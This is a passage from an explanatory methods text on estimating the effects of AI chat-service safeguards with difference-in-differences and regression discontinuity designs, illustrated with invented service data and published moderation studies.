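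Legal action can also change behaviour by itself. A lawsuit attracts news coverage, and parents may start checking their children's chats. If harmful requests fall as a result, the difference-in-differences estimate includes that fall in the safeguard's effect.

A comparison between regions would not have been possible for OpenAI's measures for teenagers, because the company did not deliberately keep any region on the old settings. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, but the company released ChatGPT for Teens, a version with extra protections, worldwide from 18 August, according to TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* (2026). If the release reached countries on different days, a short comparison might be possible, but only for someone who knew how OpenAI chose the order.

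### Rollouts where the team expects the most benefit

Deploying a safeguard where it will help most is sensible, but it can hide the safeguard's benefit. Suppose a safeguard prevents a quarter of harmful requests wherever it applies. Two regions both have a flag rate of 40 per 100,000 conversations, but the team correctly expects an event next month to raise the rate in region A to 48. The team therefore deploys the safeguard in region A, where it can prevent 12 requests per 100,000 conversations, instead of region B, where it would prevent 10.

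| Harmful requests per 100,000 conversations | Month before | Month after, without the policy | Month after, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region A (treated) | 40 | 48 | 36 |
| Region B (comparison) | 40 | 40 | 40 |

The estimate is (36 − 40) − (40 − 40) = −4, a third of the true effect of −12. The regions started with equal rates, so the bias of +8 comes entirely from S, the difference in later shocks, and matching regions on past flag rates would not have reduced it.

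If the team expected the most benefit where last month's rate was highest, the usual mean reversion makes the bias negative. Both can happen in the same rollout. In the insurance study, Ghanem and colleagues find that the sign of the bias depends on how strongly states selected on shocks after the expansion. The estimate before adjusting for differences between states is probably biased upwards if there was no such selection, but it is biased downwards if states selected as much on later shocks as on earlier ones.

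### Changes that arrive together

Even with a perfect comparison group, the estimate is the combined effect of everything that changed only for the treated group. OpenAI's recent changes show how close together such changes can be. The dates for October and early November come from OpenAI's own list, *Safety*. Moon (2026) reports the July change in *OpenAI will start notifying parents if their teen has been kicked off*.

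| Date in 2026 | Change or announcement |
|---|---|
| July | Parents with linked accounts get an alert if OpenAI bans their teen over violence |
| 18 August | ChatGPT for Teens starts, with reminders to take breaks and optional quiet hours |
| 26 October | OpenAI publishes safety information on a new model, GPT-6.1 Terra |
| 29 October | OpenAI updates its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave |
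| 30 October | OpenAI announces the limits on weapons information and past attacks |
| 5 November | OpenAI introduces GPT-6 Cyber, a model for cybersecurity |
| 16 November | OpenAI announces the warnings, account pauses and a new image classifier |

OpenAI gave no exact start date for the October limits. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) reports that they would begin "in the next few weeks". An outsider comparing September with December would therefore be measuring all of the later changes together, along with any effect of the teen version that was still growing. OpenAI plans to publish a safety report in early 2027 that covers July to December 2026. A single total for those six months would combine the periods before and after the limits, so monthly figures would be much more useful.

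The image classifier released on 16 November also creates a measurement problem. In OpenAI's evaluation, it flagged 48% fewer images than the existing tool while finding about the same number of abusive ones. If a service switched to such a classifier on the day it added warnings, flagged images could fall from 40 to about 21 per 100,000 uploads even if users' behaviour did not change. Running both classifiers on the same images for a few weeks would show how much of the fall came from the switch.

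Sometimes the parts of a package reach different people, which helps to separate their effects. The October package limits detail about past attacks for everyone and weapons information for teens. Suppose the invented service did the same, and its flag rate fell from 40 to 30 among teens and from 25 to 22 among adults. If the limit for everyone reduced both rates by the same amount, and nothing else affected the groups differently, the limit for teens reduced their rate by 7. But if the limit for everyone reduced the rate by 5 among teens and 2 among adults, the limit for teens reduced their rate by only 4.

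When all the parts of a safety change start on the same day for the same people, no analysis of the flag rate can separate their effects. The developer has to stagger the parts or settle for an estimate of the whole package.

### Testing earlier trends

Analysts usually check parallel trends by running the same comparison on months before the policy. The policy cannot have had an effect yet, unless people anticipated it, so the estimate should be close to zero. If it is significantly different from zero, the groups already had different trends.

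This test can catch a rollout that followed a sudden spike. If the gap between the regions was 0 for two months and then 15 in the month before the policy, the jump is easy to see, but an analyst can still misinterpret it. Extending the rise in a straight line predicts a gap of 30 after the policy, so if the actual gap was 8, the policy would seem to have prevented 22 requests. But if the spike was already fading and the gap would have shrunk to 6 without the policy, the policy added 2 requests.

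The test misses the problem if it lasts long enough to look normal. Suppose an organised group sent harmful requests from the treated region for three months and then mostly stopped. Without the policy, the gap would have been 15 in each of those three months and then 6. The earlier trends are parallel, but the estimate is still wrong by −9. In a job-training study that could be checked against an experiment, Ghanem and colleagues found no significant difference in earlier trends, even though the estimate was badly biased.

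#### Low power

Roth and colleagues warn that the test often misses real differences in trends because the data are too noisy. With a million conversations per region per month, the standard error of the two-region estimate was 3.4. If it was the same for the earlier months, and the treated region's rate was falling by 3 a month relative to the comparison region's, the test would detect the difference only about 14% of the time. It would miss a relative fall of 7 a month, which is enough to explain the whole estimate, almost half the time.

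The insurance study shows that passing a test for parallel trends can be weak evidence that the trends are parallel. Between 2012 and 2013, before the expansion, death rates in the expanding states fell by 2.8 per 100,000 relative to the other states. The standard error was 1.5, so the difference was not significant at the 5% level, but it was slightly larger than the estimated effect of the expansion.

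Passing the test can also make the remaining bias worse, as Jonathan Roth showed in *Should We Adjust for the Test for Pre-trends in Difference-in-Difference Designs?* (2018). Suppose the gap between two regions is shrinking by 3 a month, from 18 to 15 to 12, and the policy does nothing. By chance, the logged gap for the month before the policy is 18 instead of 15. The earlier trends now look parallel, so the study passes. But the high baseline also exaggerates the later fall to 12, so the estimated effect is −6 instead of −3. If the trends really are parallel, the estimate remains unbiased among studies that pass.

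*Beyond the Illusion of Power* (2026) reports simulations in which the treatment had no effect but the groups drifted apart by a tenth of a standard deviation each period. Without a test of earlier trends, 72% of the simulated studies found a significant effect. Among those that passed the test, 25% still did, five times the intended 5%.

#### Requiring evidence that trends are similar

The usual test assumes that trends are parallel unless the data show otherwise, so it is easier to pass with a small or noisy log. *Testing for equivalence of pre-trends in Difference-in-Differences estimation* (2023) reverses this assumption, so the analyst has to choose the largest acceptable difference in trends first and then show that the actual difference is smaller.

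In a simple version of the equivalence test, the whole 90% confidence interval for the earlier difference must lie within the acceptable range. Suppose the analyst would accept a difference of up to 3 in either direction, and the estimated difference is 1 with a standard error of 3.4. The data pass the usual test easily but fail the equivalence test, because the interval runs from −4.6 to 6.6. With the same estimated difference, the service would need about eight million conversations per region per month to pass.

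### Bounds on the effect

An analyst can ask how badly parallel trends would have to fail to change the conclusion, instead of deciding whether it holds. Ashesh Rambachan and Jonathan Roth published a widely used method for this in 2023. One version assumes that the difference in trends after the policy is at most M times the largest monthly difference before it, where the analyst chooses M.

Suppose the gap between the two regions changed by +1, −2 and +2 over the three months ending with the baseline month, so the largest change was 2 in absolute value. The estimate for the first month of the policy is −7. Ignoring sampling error, the possible effects are as follows.

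| M | Largest difference in trends | Policy's effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −7 |
| 1 | 2 | −9 to −5 |
| 2 | 4 | −11 to −3 |
| 3.5 | 7 | −14 to 0 |
| 4.5 | 9 | −16 to +2 |

The policy reduced harmful requests unless trends differed by at least 3.5 times as much as in any earlier month (M = 3.5). The right value of M depends on the rollout rule. If the team chose the region because it was the easiest to update, M = 1 may be more than enough. If the team was responding to a surge that had kept the gap high for months, M must be 4.5 to allow for the mean reversion in the earlier example, so the policy may have increased harmful requests.

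The range widens over time because the differences can accumulate. With M = 1, the gap could drift by up to 2 in each month of the policy, or up to 6 after three months. An estimate of −7 for the third month would mean an effect between −13 and −1.

Another version, for groups whose trends already differed, assumes that the difference in trends continues but may change by up to a chosen amount each month. If the treated region's rate had been falling by 2 a month relative to the comparison region's, continuing that trend gives an effect of −7 − (−2) = −5. If the difference in trends could have changed by up to 1 in either direction, the effect is between −6 and −4.

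Sampling error widens all of these ranges. A rough calculation extends each end by 1.96 standard errors, or 6.7. For M = 1, the range from −9 to −5 becomes −15.7 to 1.7, which no longer excludes an increase. Rambachan and Roth's intervals also account for noise in the earlier months, which matters here because random variation alone could easily produce monthly changes of 2.

In the insurance study, the largest earlier difference available is the fall of 2.8 between 2012 and 2013. With M = 1, the expansion's first-year effect on deaths per 100,000 adults lies between −5.4 and +0.2, and sampling error would widen that range.

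## Regression discontinuity at a classifier threshold

A developer's reasons for acting matter less when a fixed score cutoff determines who receives an intervention. Suppose the invented service uses a classifier to score each message from 0 to 1 and blocks messages that score 0.9 or more. The analyst can then compare what users do after sending messages that score just above and just below 0.9.

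Each user enters the study once, with their first message near the cutoff, because a block may have influenced their later messages. The outcome is the number of harmful requests the user sends in the 28 days after that message.

### Sharp and fuzzy designs

The design is sharp if the service blocks every message at or above the cutoff and none below it. Write S for the score, c for the cutoff and Y for later harmful requests. Then

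effect at the cutoff = lim(s↓c) E[Y | S = s] − lim(s↑c) E[Y | S = s].

The downward arrow means s approaches the cutoff from above, and the upward arrow means it approaches from below. The formula therefore gives the jump in the average outcome at 0.9.

The jump is the effect of a block only if the continuity assumption holds. Y(1) and Y(0) now stand for a user's later requests with and without a block, and the assumption is that E[Y(1) | S = s] and E[Y(0) | S = s] are both continuous at s = c. Users with higher scores can send more harmful requests later, as long as the average would rise smoothly through 0.9 both if the service blocked nobody and if it blocked everybody. Under this assumption, the jump equals E[Y(1) − Y(0) | S = c].

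Few real systems are this tidy. The service might block some messages below 0.9 because another filter caught them, and exempt some above 0.9 because they come from approved security researchers. The design is then fuzzy, because crossing the cutoff raises the chance of a block without settling it. With B = 1 for a blocked message, the effect is a ratio of two jumps:

effect = {lim(s↓c) E[Y | S = s] − lim(s↑c) E[Y | S = s]} / {lim(s↓c) E[B | S = s] − lim(s↑c) E[B | S = s]}.

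Suppose the chance of a block jumps from 0.2 to 0.8 at the cutoff, and later harmful requests fall from 0.50 to 0.41 per user. The effect of a block is

(0.41 − 0.50) / (0.8 − 0.2) = −0.09 / 0.6 = −0.15.

Crossing the cutoff changed whether a message was blocked for only 60% of these users. An average fall of 0.09 across all of them therefore implies an average fall of 0.15 among that 60%, and the 0.15 estimate applies only to that group. It also requires that crossing the cutoff affect later requests only through the block and never prevent a message from being blocked.

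The division also magnifies sampling error. If the fall of 0.09 has a standard error of 0.03, the estimated effect has a standard error of about 0.05 and a 95% confidence interval from −0.25 to −0.05. If the chance of a block had jumped by only 0.1, the standard error would have been about 0.3, too large for the estimate to be useful.

### Fitting lines near the cutoff

Hardly any messages score exactly 0.9, so the analyst has to use a range of scores, and comparing plain averages on either side of the cutoff can mislead. Suppose later requests rise by 0.02 for each 0.01 of score, and scores are evenly spread. Users between 0.90 and 0.95 would then average 0.10 more requests than users between 0.85 and 0.90, even without blocks. A true fall of 0.09 at the cutoff would look like a rise of 0.01.

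The usual solution is a local linear regression, which fits a separate line on each side:

Y = α + τZ + β(S − c) + γZ(S − c) + error.

Z is 1 for scores at or above the cutoff and 0 below it, β is the slope below the cutoff, γ is the change in slope, and τ is the gap between the two lines at the cutoff. Running the same regression with B in place of Y gives the jump in blocks.

Messages nearer the cutoff are better evidence, so analysts often give each one a weight of 1 − |S − c|/h and drop messages further away than h, the bandwidth. With c = 0.9 and h = 0.05, a message at 0.91 has a weight of 0.8 and a message at 0.94 a weight of 0.2. A curve in the true relationship can be mistaken for a jump if the bandwidth is wide, but narrowing it leaves fewer messages, and halving it raises the standard error by roughly 40%. A common rule is to choose the bandwidth that minimises the expected squared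 error, which accounts for both problems. The analyst should then try others, since an effect that appears at only one bandwidth is probably caused by the fit.

### The Facebook study

The closest real example is *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2023), a study of 412 million public Facebook comments that 1.3 million American adults wrote in English between June and August 2022. A classifier scored each comment for violence and incitement. Above one threshold, Facebook hid the comment from anyone who had not chosen to see all comments. Above a higher threshold, it deleted the comment and warned the author.

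The design was fuzzy because a comment that scored below a threshold could still be removed after user reports, and one that scored above it could be left up because of other systems. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues took each user's first comment within 0.05 of a threshold and followed the user for 7, 14, 21 or 28 days. They counted the user's posts and comments, and measured rule-breaking by the number that Facebook hid or deleted. Repeat offenders were also barred from posting for a day, and the follow-up excludes that day.

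The table gives the estimated effect of a deletion per user. An asterisk marks statistical significance at the 5% level.

| Days followed | First-time offenders: comments | First-time offenders: rule-breaking | Repeat offenders: comments | Repeat offenders: rule-breaking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | −4.55* | −0.117* | −3.37 | −0.107* |
| 14 | −5.72* | −0.144* | −6.11 | −0.155* |
| 21 | −3.95 | −0.196* | −11.07 | −0.166 |
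| 28 | −1.99 | −0.192* | −9.84 | −0.277* |

First-time offenders just below the deletion threshold made an average of 13 comments in the following week, and Facebook acted against an average of 0.23 of them. Relative to these averages, deletion cut rule-breaking by about half and commenting by about a third. If rule-breaking had fallen only in proportion to commenting, it would have dropped by about 0.08, so roughly two thirds of the first week's improvement may come from people commenting less. A flag rate, which divides by the number of conversations, would miss most of that part.

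Horta Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that deletion deterred users from breaking rules but not, in the long run, from commenting. The evidence for this contrast is suggestive at best. The 28-day interval for first-time offenders' comments runs from −10.1 to 6.1, so commenting may still have been down by as much as in the first week. The figures are also running totals, and about 60% of the 28-day reduction in rule-breaking had appeared by day 7, although this comparison is rough because fewer users had a full 28 days of data. The effect had not reversed by day 28, but most of it probably came early.

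The study also followed the threads in which the comments appeared.

| Thread length before the comment | Whose later comments | Effect on comments | Effect on rule-breaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 or fewer | Everyone's | −13.2* | −0.95* |
| 20 or fewer | Other people's | −7.4* | −0.88* |
| More than 20 | Everyone's | +43.2 | +2.27 |
| More than 20 | Other people's | −34.0 | +1.39 |

In short threads, most of the fall in rule-breaking came from people other than the author, perhaps because they had no threat to reply to. The estimates for long threads are too noisy to show much. The interval for everyone's comments, for example, runs from −83 to 169. The user-level results are the relevant ones for a chat service, because a private chat has no other participants.

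#### Hiding without deleting

None of the 24 estimates for hiding a comment was statistically significant, and some were precise. For first-time offenders over seven days, the interval for the effect on rule-breaking runs from −0.011 to 0.026, so hiding prevented at most about a tenth as much as deletion did. One likely reason for the difference is that Facebook told authors about deletions. But the hiding threshold was lower, so hiding might have worked better on the more serious comments that Facebook deleted.

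*Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (Grüning and Katsaros, 2026) reports a similar result from two randomised trials on the neighbourhood network Nextdoor, with 100,000 users each. In the later trial, the site filtered treated users' newsfeeds to hide posts and comments that scored at least 0.70 for toxicity. Views of offensive posts fell by 95%, but treated users wrote about as many offensive posts and comments as before. The trials randomised who saw the content, not whose content the site hid, so they do not repeat Facebook's test of the effect on authors.

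Comments just below Facebook's deletion threshold were mostly hidden already, so the study measures the effect of deleting a comment instead of hiding it. Similarly, a chat model may refuse a message that passes the filter. The invented service's −0.15 is therefore the effect of blocking a message compared with letting the model answer or refuse it.

### Flagged edits on Wikipedia and notes on X

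Two studies of Wikipedia use the same design to measure how moderators respond to a classifier. A tool called RCFilters marks recent edits in different colours when their score for likely damage passes one of three thresholds, and volunteers decide whether to undo them. *Effects of algorithmic flagging on fairness* (2020) analyses human edits from 23 language editions that scored within 0.03 of a threshold. Its model for English Wikipedia gives the following chances that someone undid an edit within 48 hours.

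| Flag | Just below the threshold | Just above it |
|---|---|---|
| Maybe damaging | about 6% | about 17% |
| Likely damaging | about 25% | about 47% |
| Very likely damaging | about 73% | about 80% |

Wang and Zhu (2022), in *How are ML-Based Online Content Moderation Systems Actually Used?*, found much smaller jumps in 17 of the editions. They used about four million edits from 2019 and 2020 and the same window of 0.03. The largest jump was about 3 percentage points, at the highest threshold. The overall jumps at the two lower thresholds were close to zero, but in small communities the jump at the lowest threshold was about 2.4 points.

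These two studies cover the same tool in nearly the same period, but they differ on both the size of the effect and where it is strongest. This may be because they handled changes in Wikipedia's thresholds differently. *Effects of algorithmic flagging on fairness* used server records to find the threshold in force when each edit was made. Wang and Zhu's equation lets thresholds differ between languages but not between dates. If the invented service's cutoff had been 0.90 for half of the log and 0.92 for the rest, an analyst who used 0.90 throughout would see only half of the jump at 0.90. To avoid this error, a developer should store the cutoff alongside each score.

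A cutoff on X, formerly Twitter, produced a clearer result about post authors. A correction that users write for a misleading post appears publicly only if its helpfulness score reaches 0.4. *Can Crowdchecking Curb Misinformation?* compares posts on either side of that score. The study covered 264,600 posts from mid-2024 and early 2025, and authors were 32% more likely to delete a post with a public correction, according to the University of Rochester's *The most effective online fact-checkers?*. Deletion of the corrected post does not show whether its author later posted fewer misleading claims. Of these studies, only Facebook's measures how people behave after the system acts against them, which is what an AI developer would most like to know.

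### What the estimate leaves out

The −0.15 is the effect of blocking a borderline request on that user's later behaviour. Suppose the service blocks 50,000 messages a month, 2,000 of which score between 0.90 and 0.92. For those 2,000, the estimate implies about 300 fewer harmful requests over the next four weeks. Multiplying by all 50,000 would give 7,500, but most of the other messages scored much higher. Their senders may be committed fraudsters who ignore a block, or people who would have sent many more requests and have more to cut back, and we can't tell which from the data at 0.9.

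The estimate also misses any effect on users the service never blocks. If news of the blocks led every user to send 0.05 fewer harmful requests, the averages on both sides of the cutoff would fall by 0.05 and the jump between them would stay the same, so the estimate would understate how much the policy reduced harmful requests.

This omission can reverse a conclusion. Imai, Nishida and Okamoto (2026), in *Evaluating Threshold Policies in Randomized Threshold Designs*, reanalysed a trial in Malawi that offered some pupils a cash award if they finished in the top 15% of an exam. Among pupils near the cutoff, winners scored higher on a test the next year, so a regression discontinuity makes the scheme look good. But the paper estimates that having the target lowered scores by more than twice as much, perhaps by discouraging pupils who thought it out of reach, so the total effect on pupils at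 the cutoff was negative.

They could estimate this only because the trial had randomly chosen which pupils faced a cutoff. They also assumed that the scheme did not change how pupils ranked against one another, and derived a range of possible effects for cases where it did. A chat service's log of scores and blocks contains no comparison group without a cutoff.

*Effects of algorithmic flagging on fairness* has the same limitation. The jumps show that flags changed what moderators did with borderline edits, but not whether Wikipedia as a whole undid more edits after introducing the tool. An attempt to compare edits before and after the tool's introduction failed because the rate of undone edits varied too much over time.

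### Users who reword their messages

People can influence their score without invalidating the comparison, but as Imai and colleagues explain, the design fails when they can control it precisely. Someone who tones down a request usually can't tell whether it will score 0.899 or 0.901, so chance still decides which side of the threshold it lands on. But a chat user can try again within seconds, using each block as a clue to how to reword the request.

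Suppose a user sends a message that scores 0.97, is blocked, and rewords it until it scores 0.89 and goes through. If the analyst takes each user's first message between 0.85 and 0.95, this persistent user enters the sample just below the cutoff. Suppose also that 1,000 other users enter on each side and average 0.5 later harmful requests, while 100 persistent users, who average 2, enter below the cutoff. The average below the cutoff rises to (500 + 200)/1,100 = 0.64. Crossing the cutoff then seems to prevent 0.14 requests per user, even if blocks have no effect.

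A density test checks for this bunching by measuring whether the number of users jumps at the cutoff. Here there are 1,100 users just below and 1,000 just above. The difference of 100 has a standard error of about √2,100 = 46, so it is just large enough for the test to detect. With a tenth as many users, the same proportion of persistent users would cause the same bias, but the test would probably miss it. The test would also miss the problem if some users sought out blocks to test the filter while an equal number avoided them, because the counts would balance even though the two sides held different people.

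A better defence is to use the score of each user's first attempt. The analyst can take each user's first message above some low score, such as 0.5, and keep the user only if that message scores near the cutoff. This excludes the user who began at 0.97. Removing recently blocked users also helps, since they may already have learned what the filter catches.

The density test has no clear meaning if the analyst counts every message. Blocked users reword their messages and resend them, so the block changes both the number of messages in the log and their scores. *Ask More, Hear Less* (2026) describes a similar case, where players who have played a game for a certain time see a prompt to review it. The prompt is meant to produce extra reviews, so a jump in the number of reviews is an effect of the prompt and can't be used to test the design.

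Analysts can also check for jumps at the cutoff in traits measured before the message was sent. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues repeated their whole analysis using comments and rule-breaking from before the scored comment, and found no significant jumps. They also found no sign of manipulation in a density test. Wang and Zhu checked features such as the length of an edit and its number of links. For the invented service, the most useful check would be the number of harmful requests in the previous month, because it would help identify persistent users.

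### Other causes of a jump

The estimated effect of the block includes the effect of anything else that starts at the same score. Suppose the service also warns every user who scores 0.9 or more, including those whose messages it lets through, and the warning alone reduces later requests by 0.03. The block then accounts for only 0.06 of the 0.09 fall, and its effect is −0.06/0.6 = −0.10. On some editions of Wikipedia, bots undid edits that passed the highest threshold, so the jump there combines the effects of the bots and the flag. A developer can estimate the two effects separately by starting the warning at 0.85 and the block at 0.9.

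Retraining the classifier changes what a score means. A message that scored 0.91 under the old version may score 0.86 under the new one, so an analyst who rescores old messages will put some blocked users on the wrong side of the cutoff. The analysis needs the score the service used when it decided whether to block the message. Each version of the classifier needs its own analysis, and the analyst can then combine the estimates. Errors in the classifier used to count later harmful requests can also bias the result, even when the cutoff and scores are right.

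The developer may also have put the cutoff where behaviour already changes. For example, an extortion gang might use a template that always scores between 0.90 and 0.92, and the developer might have chosen 0.9 to catch it. Even without a block, the gang's accounts would send far more harmful requests than users just below the cutoff, so continuity fails. This biases the estimate upward and could hide a real reduction. A density test might detect the cluster even though users did not manipulate their scores. A more direct check is to look for a jump in harmful requests at 0.9 in logs from before the service blocked anything.

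### When the threshold moves

When a service changes its cutoff, the analyst can compare over time as well as between scores. Suppose the service lowers its cutoff from 0.9 to 0.8. Messages scoring from 0.8 to 0.9 can now be blocked, while messages scoring from 0.7 to 0.8 remain below the cutoff and serve as the comparison. The analyst groups users by the score of their first attempt in each period.

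| Later harmful requests per user | Cutoff at 0.9 | Cutoff at 0.8 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt scored 0.8 to 0.9 | 0.46 | 0.37 | −0.09 |
| First attempt scored 0.7 to 0.8 | 0.30 | 0.27 | −0.03 |
| Difference-in-differences | | | −0.06 |

If the share of blocked messages rose from zero to 60% in the upper band and stayed at zero in the lower one, the average effect of a block was −0.06/0.6 = −0.10. This average covers the whole band from 0.8 to 0.9, so it is more useful than an estimate at a single score for deciding whether lowering the cutoff was worthwhile.

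But parallel trends must hold between the two bands, which is doubtful if the developer lowered the cutoff because of a surge of requests scoring 0.85. Rewording can again bias the estimate. Users who used to get through at 0.85 may now aim for 0.78, and if the analyst used the score of their final attempt, the most persistent people would move from the treated band into the comparison band, making the block look more effective than it was.

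A narrower method, difference-in-discontinuities, compares the jump at 0.8 before and after the move. Suppose the service already showed a warning at scores of 0.8 and above, and later requests fell by 0.02 at 0.8 before the move and by 0.05 after it. The extra fall is 0.03, so a block reduces later requests by 0.03/0.6 = 0.05 for users at 0.8. Together with the −0.15 at 0.9, this suggests that blocks reduce later requests by less at lower scores, as expected if more of the senders there meant no harm.

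According to *Ask More, Hear Less*, this comparison requires that any jump from other causes stay the same size, that nothing else change at that cutoff on the same date, and that the launch affect behaviour near the cutoff only through the intervention. The warning therefore does not bias the comparison as long as the service does not rewrite it in the same week. In *Difference-in-Discontinuities*, Picchetti, Pinto and Shinoki (2024) provide tests for one of the method's assumptions and ways to check how much the result depends on those assumptions. When they reanalysed an earlier study of relaxed budget rules, most of its conclusions held up.

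The old cutoff of 0.9 can also be used to check the original estimate of −0.15. After the move, the service blocks messages on both sides of 0.9 at the same rate, so the jump in later requests there should disappear. If it remains, something other than the block caused at least part of it, and the estimate was wrong.

Neither comparison measures deterrence among users who were never blocked. In the example, the fall of 0.03 in the comparison band could be a spillover if the lower cutoff made people more careful in general. To find out, the developer would have to randomly assign users to the old or new cutoff, then compare everyone in the two groups, whatever their scores.

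## Cutoffs in dates, ages and usage limits

The launch date of a safety change is also a cutoff. In regression discontinuity in time, the calendar date is the running variable. The analyst fits one line to the days just before the launch and another to the days just after, and the estimate is the gap between the lines on launch day. An interrupted time series is similar but relies on a long-run trend, whereas regression discontinuity in time needs the flag rate to move smoothly only for a few weeks.

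In 2018 the economists Catherine Hausman and David Rapson reviewed studies of this kind and explained why a date is a weaker cutoff than a score. A bigger log supplies more messages close to a classifier threshold, but it doesn't add days close to a launch date. If local events make the invented service's daily flag rate vary around its trend with a standard deviation of 4 per 100,000, the estimated jump has a standard error of about 3 with two weeks of data on each side and 4.3 with one week, even if the service logs a billion conversations a day.

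Those figures also rest on the assumption that the days are independent. But one day's rate tends to resemble the next day's (serial correlation), so a week-long surge that begins two days after the launch can look like an effect of the change. Adding more days reduces the noise but makes the estimate depend on a long trend again. As a compromise, Hausman and Rapson suggest estimating weekday and seasonal patterns from a long log, removing them, and then looking for a jump in a short window.

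When the cutoff is a date, the density test can't detect whether users hurried to send requests before the launch, because each date occurs exactly once. Counting conversations per day can't establish this either, because the change itself may alter how many people use the service.

Other changes made on the same day are the hardest problem to fix. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) announced break reminders, homework reminders, scheduled study hours, warnings before image uploads and stricter rules on emotional language, all on 18 August. A jump in teenagers' flag rate on that date would be the combined effect of all these changes. Some of the jump might come from the rate's denominator, since a homework tool can change the number of ordinary conversations without affecting harmful requests.

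### The days around a launch

The days around a launch may be the worst evidence for a regression discontinuity, even though the data closest to a cutoff are usually the best. News of a new refusal policy brings in curious people, and some users send forbidden requests to see what happens. Developers also tend to release a change gradually, so most users may not have it on the first day.

In this example, the policy lowers the flag rate from 40 to 30 among users who have it, and the service rolls it out to users over four days.

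| Day | Users with the policy | Flag rate without testing | Extra requests from testing | Logged flag rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before launch | 0% | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Launch day | 25% | 37.5 | 8 | 45.5 |
| Day 1 | 50% | 35 | 5 | 40 |
| Day 2 | 75% | 32.5 | 2 | 34.5 |
| Day 3 onwards | 100% | 30 | 0 | 30 |

A straight line fitted to the first seven days of the policy starts at 41.9, so the estimated effect is an increase of 1.9, while the true effect is a reduction of 10. Treating the gradual release as a fuzzy design makes the error larger. Only 25% of users had the policy on launch day, so the analyst would divide that day's rise of 5.5 by 0.25 and report an increase of 22.

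The usual remedy is a "doughnut", which leaves out the days around the launch. Without the first three days, the line after the launch is flat at 30 and the estimate is −10. But the analyst has to extend the lines across the gap, so the wider the gap, the more an error in the slope distorts the estimate. If the slope after the launch is wrong by 0.5 a day, a three-day gap adds an error of 1.5 and a three-week gap adds 10.5, slightly more than the estimated effect. The analyst should choose the gap from the rollout record, because trying several gaps and picking one can usually produce a favourable result.

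The gap would have to be long for ChatGPT for Teens. The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens and will auto-enrol under-18s* reports that the release was due to take up to two weeks, and MacRumors' *OpenAI Announces ChatGPT for Teens With Built-In Safeguards and Learning Prompts* (2026) gives 8 September as the expected date of full availability in Australia. Leaving out those weeks means comparing the middle of August with September, and many American teenagers go back to school in between. If OpenAI's logs record when each account received the teen version, it could avoid this problem by comparing accounts that had already switched with accounts still waiting.

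### Users just under and just over 18

When a service has stricter rules for teenagers, an analyst can compare users a few weeks short of their 18th birthday with users a few weeks past it. Birthdays are spread over the year, so a news story or a new model affects both groups. If users just under 18 average 0.20 harmful requests a month and users just over 18 average 0.26, the rules prevent 0.06 harmful requests per user per month, provided nothing else changes at 18. This estimate applies to users close to 18, and the effect on 13-year-olds may be different.

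Users can't change their true date of birth, but a service often has only the date they typed in. A 15-year-old who wants the adult version may enter a date that makes them just 18. If such users are also more interested in forbidden topics, they raise the average number of harmful requests among accounts just above the cutoff and make the teen rules look more effective than they are. A density test can help detect this, because false birthdays would produce too many accounts with a stated age just over 18. It is safer still to use birth dates that users entered before the developer announced the rules.

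#### Australia's age limit for social media

A 2024 Australian law, in effect since December 2025, requires social media companies to take reasonable steps to keep under-16s from holding accounts. Barnes, Hall and colleagues surveyed 408 adolescents just before the law took effect and about three months afterwards (*Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act*, 2026). They used a regression discontinuity at age 16 and found no clear jump in daily use or in time spent (P ≥ 0.60).

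This is weak evidence that the law did nothing, because Barnes and colleagues planned the sample to have an 80% chance of detecting a very large difference in daily use, 45 percentage points. Daily use fell from 78% to 69% among those aged 14 and 15 and rose from 80% to 89% among those over 16. A difference-in-differences calculation from these figures gives an effect of −18 percentage points, assuming the two age groups would have had parallel trends without the law. The discontinuity design would probably have missed an effect of that size.

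Age also changes over time, unlike a classifier score attached to a message. The study compared participants by their age at the follow-up survey. Someone who was 16 years and one month old by then had been under the law for its first two months. If that person had lost an account or changed their habits, the effect carried over into the group above the cutoff, and the comparison understates what the law did. The same problem arises with an 18-year-old who left a chatbot's teen version last month.

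The law was weakly enforced, and more than 85% of the participants under 16 still used the restricted platforms. The study therefore estimates the effect of being covered by the law, which could be small even if losing an account has a large effect on the few who lose one.

#### When the service predicts age

Many teenagers do not give their real age, so OpenAI also estimates it. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists stated age, account age, the times of day when someone is active and usage patterns over time as signals. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* adds "general topics you talk about". The topics are a problem for an analyst because they may come from the same messages as the harmful requests.

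Suppose a service has 1,000 users aged 17 and 1,000 aged 19. In each group, 100 people send two requests about school violence and the rest send none, so both groups average 0.20 requests per user. If the system treats such requests as a sign of youth and moves 50 of the 19-year-olds who sent them into the teen version, the averages become 300/1,050 = 0.29 for predicted teens and 100/950 = 0.11 for predicted adults. The teen rules then appear to increase harmful requests, although nobody has changed their behaviour.

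An analyst who knows users' true birth dates can still use them as the running variable in a fuzzy design, which allows for imperfect age prediction. If 90% of users just under 18 have the teen version and 15% of those just over 18 still do, the chance of having it drops by 75 percentage points at the cutoff. Dividing the difference of 0.06 by 0.75 gives an estimated 0.08 harmful requests prevented a month by the teen version among users whose version changes at 18. Some adults will have the teen version because OpenAI defaults to it when the system is unsure of a user's age.

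Verified birth dates are accurate, but adults who want the restricted material have the most reason to verify their age. A sample of verified accounts would therefore contain too many of these adults just over 18.

Without true birth dates, the analyst could use the prediction score as the running variable, comparing accounts that scored just above and just below the level that triggers the teen version. Only requests sent after an account was scored would count, and each account has to stay in its original group, as in the comparison of teens with adults. The result would describe accounts whose age is hard to predict, some of which belong to adults.

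#### What else changes at 18

Even when a user's recorded birthday is correct, several things change at 18. According to OpenAI's *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18*, the teen protections and any link to a parent's account end together. The parent no longer receives safety alerts, and the quiet hours they set stop applying. A jump in harmful requests at 18 could therefore come from the loss of a parent's supervision as much as from the model's looser rules. Many people also finish school or gain the right to buy alcohol around this age, which may change what they ask about.

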